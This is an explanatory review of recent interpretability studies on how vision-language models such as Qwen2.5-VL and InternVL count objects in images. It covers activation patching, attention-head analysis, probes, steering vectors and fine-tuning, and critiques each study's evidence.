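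The result doesn't prove that such a relay exists. Larger numbers also produced more similar activity, roughly as on a logarithmic scale, so the model might need more layers to separate eight from nine even if it estimated the whole group at once. The researchers also rescaled each number's probabilities to its own maximum, so the results show when a number becomes readable but not how clearly it can be read.

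Drawing lines that divided an image into four regions raised accuracy for 10 to 20 objects from 10.0 to 50.4 per cent. This is consistent with a counter with a limited range, since each region holds fewer objects. But the model must then combine the regional counts, and taking the largest one would not give the total.

Qwen2.5-VL's low accuracy is a further reason for caution. The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports that the model was right on only 31 to 44 per cent of pictures of identical shapes, depending on the question's wording and position. Whatever the internal counter is, either its total is often wrong or the model's answer often fails to match it.

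### Whether this is counting one by one

The model's internal count would be best described as a running total across the image. As in one-by-one counting, later objects carry larger numbers, and the answer usually matches the largest. But each layer processes all image tokens together, so "later" refers to an object's position in the picture, not to when the model counts it.

The internal count may be a running total of covered area rather than of objects. Hasani and colleagues made each shape the size of one patch for these experiments, so a total of covered area would rise by the same amount at every shape. It would also continue after being moved and reach its maximum at the last shape. The photographs provide some evidence against this, because real objects vary in size, but the pattern was weakest there.

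For text, the model relied heavily on commas. When the researchers gave every comma the activity of the first one, the probability of the correct number fell by 0.75 in lists of one repeated word and by 0.97 in mixed lists. Because the number of commas usually tracks the number of items, a model could answer correctly by counting commas instead of the items themselves.

Correct counting should also give the same total in any order. Jia and colleagues tested this by letting VLMs place numbered tags on an image and telling them to work through the objects forwards or backwards. In Qwen3-VL-8B, reversing the order changed the answer 51.5 percentage points more often than repeating the same order did. The difference was 21.7 points in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and only 0.7 points in Gemini 3.7 Flash, well within chance variation. The researchers also secretly removed or added a tag, and the models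 that placed tags precisely tended to change their answers to match, so for those models the tags served as the count.

Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Getting to the Point*, trained VLMs to write the coordinates of each object before giving the number of objects. This is much closer to one-by-one counting, since every object gets its own entry in a list. They trained the models on pictures of one to nine shapes and tested them on 10 to 18. The last column of the table is based on how many coordinates the model wrote, rather than the number it gave.

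| | Trained to answer directly | Trained to point, then answer | Coordinates counted by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 30.9% | 19.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32.0% | 46.2% | 95.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 30.2% | 72.2% | 92.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 45.5% | 97.3% | 97.9% |

All four models learned to list objects by their coordinates, and this worked beyond the training range, but only InternVL3.5 could reliably turn a longer list into a number. When the models instead wrote an "X" for each object, they still did well on one to nine objects but much worse on larger numbers, so the coordinates helped in some way beyond giving the models extra steps.

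The same team patched image tokens layer by layer, replacing them with tokens from another picture. In the 7B Qwen2.5-VL, this stopped affecting the answer at around layers 18 to 22. The change was more gradual, and depended more on the number of objects, when the model answered directly than when it pointed first. This suggests that the same model uses the image differently for the two ways of answering.

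### From image tokens to attention heads

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied how the count gets from the image to the answer. They also used the 7B Qwen2.5-VL, mainly with black dots, all 4 pixels in radius, on a white background. They made pairs of images that had the same layout apart from the number of dots. They then copied the activity of one group of tokens at a time from the first image to the second, and recorded how often the answer for the second switched to the first image's number. They call this method Visual Activation Patching.

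Across 100 pairs, patching all the image tokens had a strong effect up to about layer 15. The effect then dropped sharply, while the effect of patching the last prompt token, just before the answer, rose to a peak at layer 23. Patching the question tokens made almost no difference. Che and colleagues conclude that the count moves from the image to the last token at layers 15 to 22. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL showed the same pattern. In the older LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens lost their influence but the last prompt token didn't gain it.

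This seems to conflict with *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, where patching the last token had little effect. However, the two studies used different tasks and may have patched different layers. Patching the last token can only work after that token has received the information, so it may fail at one layer but work a few layers later.

Che and colleagues then patched the attention heads of Qwen2.5-VL one at a time. The model has 28 layers with 28 heads each, and 43 of these 784 heads (5.5 per cent) had more than a small effect on the answer.

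To find out what a head contributes, they developed HeadLens, which converts its output into scores for words and numerals:

scores = U · T(h · W) + c

Here h is the head's output, and W contains the weights that add it to the token's shared activity. T is a translator, trained separately for each layer, that converts this contribution into the form used at the end of the model. U and c belong to the output layer. Che and colleagues used the top-scoring tokens, together with the effect of patching and what each head attended to, to describe four kinds of head:

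- Visual grounding heads, mostly in layer 1, attend to the objects and produce words for colour and shape.
- Cross-modal routing heads, mainly in layers 18 to 24, take information from the image tokens and pass it on as number.
- Counting aggregation heads, in late layers, draw mainly on text tokens and produce numerals that often match the answer.
- Awareness heads, of which they found two, produce "1" whenever an object is present, or mix numerals with words such as "unnecessary" and "difficult".

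The table gives their measurements for six of the heads. The last column shows how often the correct number was the highest-scoring token in HeadLens.

| Head | Effect when patched | Attention on the image | Correct number ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.80 | 3% | 55% |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.72 | 31% | 77% |
| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.52 | 94% | 3% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 0.39 | 90% | 0% |
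| Layer 22, head 13 | 0.29 | 54% | 48% |
| Layer 19, head 23 | 0.15 | 54% | 14% |

The heads' roles differ most clearly between layer 26 and head 10 in layer 18. Heads in layer 26 strongly affect the answer and produce the right numeral without relying much on the image. Head 10 in layer 18 draws almost entirely on the image but rarely produces the right numeral, so either its output is not yet a number or HeadLens can't translate it. Only 13 per cent of its attention to the image falls on the dots, which is more than their share of the image tokens but leaves plenty for the background, where Hasani and colleagues found much of the count.

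The categories overlap, as the last two heads in the table meet the numerical criteria for both routing and aggregation. The category names are also more speculative than the patching results. For example, a head that produces the word "difficult" for larger numbers could be responding to number in a way that the translator maps onto that word, without estimating difficulty.

### Training the heads to count better

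Che and colleagues used these findings to improve counting. They fine-tuned the models on 8,000 simple images of dots or coloured polygons. In selected layers, they pushed attention towards the objects, and they sharpened the attention of heads that had mattered in the patching experiments. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 73.5 to 84.8 per cent on realistic computer-generated pictures and from 58.8 to 64.2 per cent on photographs. The average gain was 8.36 percentage points on these two tests and 1.6 points on a third, CountBenchQA.

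Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images gave an average gain of 4.6 points, more than half of the total. Directing attention to the objects added about 2.1, and sharpening the chosen heads another 1.7. The gains from the last two steps suggest that the analysis was useful. To show that it had identified the right heads, the researchers would need to sharpen the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) earlier redirected attention towards objects without analysing individual heads, and found only modest gains.

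Accuracy on three general tests of visual reasoning rose by an average of 1.5 points, whereas training on colour and shape lowered it by 0.3. Che and colleagues attribute this to heads that counting shares with other tasks. When they combined the 20 most important heads for each task, more than a third of the set was common to counting and reasoning. That is at least ten shared heads, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. So the overlap is real, but some of the shared heads may just help to produce short or numerical answers.

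### Steering towards the correct answer

Che and colleagues traced how the count reaches the last token. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes on that token's activity to predict the true number, the number the model would answer, and whether the answer would be wrong. They tested two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models on images of one to nine objects in the same or different colours and shapes. The objects were all a fixed size, so the area they covered grew with their number, and these probes too could have relied on area.

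Most kinds of probe could read the true number well, and from earlier layers than they could read the model's answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues then compared the directions used by the probes for the true number and for the model's answer, with a measure that is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The scores were close to 0 for the more flexible probes and higher, but still far from 1, for linear probes. They conclude that the models often hold the correct number but produce their answers from a differently organized part of the activity.

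Low scores alone are weak evidence for this. The researchers trained each probe on about 936 images, but a token's activity can have thousands of values, so many different sets of weights might predict equally well. Even two probes trained for the same target could then have different directions. Training two probes on the true number, each with half of the images, would show how much disagreement to expect.

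The steering experiment provides a more direct test. It used only InternVL2-1B, the smallest model. Let y be the true number, ŷ the model's original answer, and w the probe's weights for a given number. The steering direction is

d = (w_y − w_ŷ) / ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖

and the new activity is

x′ = x + α · RMS(x) · d

Here x is the activity of the last prompt token at the probe's best layer, and RMS(x) is the typical size of its values. The researchers set the strength α between 5 and 65. If the model answered "four" for five apples, they would move the activity along the direction from the probe's "four" to its "five".

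On images with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27 per cent to a peak of 46 per cent. On two of the other three sets it rose by about 6 to 8 points. Random directions had little effect when weak and lowered accuracy when strong. The probe's direction therefore affects the answer differently from an arbitrary disturbance.

However, the researchers needed the correct answer to choose the direction, so the method can't be used to improve the model's counting on new pictures. Using the correct answer also makes the comparison with random directions uneven. When the model is already right, w_y and w_ŷ are the same, so there is no direction to push in. Steering towards the true number can therefore correct mistakes but not spoil correct answers, while a random push can do both. A fairer test would steer towards a wrong number chosen in advance, such as eight, and check whether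 the model answers "eight".

The added vectors were also large. InternVL2-1B has 896 values per token, so at a strength of about 30 the added vector is as long as the original activity. Even with the correct answer built into the direction, more than half the answers were still wrong in the best case. Steering the last token might also change which numeral the model is about to produce without changing any internal count. Asking whether there are more than four apples would help distinguish a changed count from a changed numeral, because the answer depends on the number but isn't a numeral.

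Hasani and colleagues had run a version of the fairer test. They averaged the activity for items at each position, then subtracted one position's average from another's, such as the third from the sixth. Adding this difference to the third item's activity should make it behave like the sixth. They scored the effect as the average of the rise in the new answer's probability and the fall in the old one's, so that 1 would be a complete switch. In images, the score was 0.47 for a shift of one position, 0.62 for two, 0.33 for three and 0.25 for four. The researchers chose the target number, which was not the correct answer, so this is better evidence that a direction can control the count.

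### Asking again when an error is likely

When one of their error probes predicted a mistake, El-Shangiti and colleagues showed the model its answer, told it the answer was definitely wrong and asked for the correct count. Accuracy rose by as much as 15.6 percentage points, from 34.6 to 50.2 per cent, for InternVL2-4B on images with varied colours and shapes.

In that case, asking again after every answer worked slightly better still, at 50.9 per cent. Using the probe was more accurate than always asking again in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and image set, including photographs, less accurate in seven and equally accurate in one. The probe most clearly helped InternVL2-1B, which often changed correct answers when challenged.

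On the computer-generated images, that model corrected about 8 to 17 per cent of the mistakes that the probes caught. Picking at random from the other eight numbers would correct 12.5 per cent. Most of the model's gain therefore seems to have come from the probes' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, not from the second attempt itself. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25 to 61 per cent, which suggests that it could often reach the right number when asked again.

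Predicting an error doesn't require a code for the correct number. Models make more mistakes when there are more objects, so a probe could predict errors by detecting crowded images. El-Shangiti and colleagues think this explains the success of error probes on the image encoder, and it may also partly explain the results for the last token.

### Tokens, heads, directions and tuned units

The three sets of experiments mostly fit together as stages of one process, although they differ in what the researchers changed.

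| | Hasani and colleagues | Che and colleagues | El-Shangiti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they changed | Activity of items or image regions | Groups of tokens and single heads | One direction in the last prompt token |
| Main VLM for these tests | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2-1B |
| What determined the new number | Another context or a chosen shift | Another image | The correct answer |
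| Proposed account | A running count builds up across the image | Heads move the count to the last token | The answer does not follow the count already present |

Hasani and colleagues could read the numbers from one to nine by about layer 16, just as the image tokens in Che and colleagues' experiment began to lose their influence. This suggests that the last token holds the count before the model turns it into a numeral. However, Hasani and colleagues also shifted the count by changing image tokens at layers 21 to 26, which fits less well because these tokens should matter little by then. Changing several layers at once may have strengthened the weak influence the tokens still had.

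The accounts place errors at different stages, but a model could err at all of them. The count may already be wrong in the image tokens, the heads may fail to pass it on, or the last layers may turn it into the wrong numeral. Patching a correct count into each stage of a run with a wrong answer would show which of these happened.

None of these experiments tested for single units with a preferred numerosity. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a token's activity has 3,584 values and a head's output has 128. Each value corresponds to what studies of image-recognition networks call a unit, so patching one token at one layer changes 3,584 units together. Steering changes many units by different amounts. The experiments can therefore show that a population code affects the answer, but not whether any unit in it is tuned to number.

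A direction can behave like a tuned unit even if no single unit does. The probe's score for "five" is a weighted sum of the whole token's activity. If the probe works, this score is higher for pictures of five objects than for pictures of four or six, so its tuning curve peaks at five. But the weights come from training on labelled numbers, so the peak shows that such a sum can be computed from the activity, not that the model computes it. The differences between positions that Hasani and colleagues used look more like a monotonic code, in which activity moves further along a path as the count rises. Because they calculated a separate difference for each pair of positions, their results do not show that adding the same difference always raises the count by one.

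To connect the two lines of work, researchers could measure tuning curves for individual units of the image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL. They could then patch only the units with a clear preferred number and compare the effect with patching the same number of other units. A small effect might only mean that the unpatched units carry the same information, as with unit removal in image classifiers. Using pictures with the same total area but different numbers of objects, and others with the same number but different areas, would show whether the patched units pass on number or total area.
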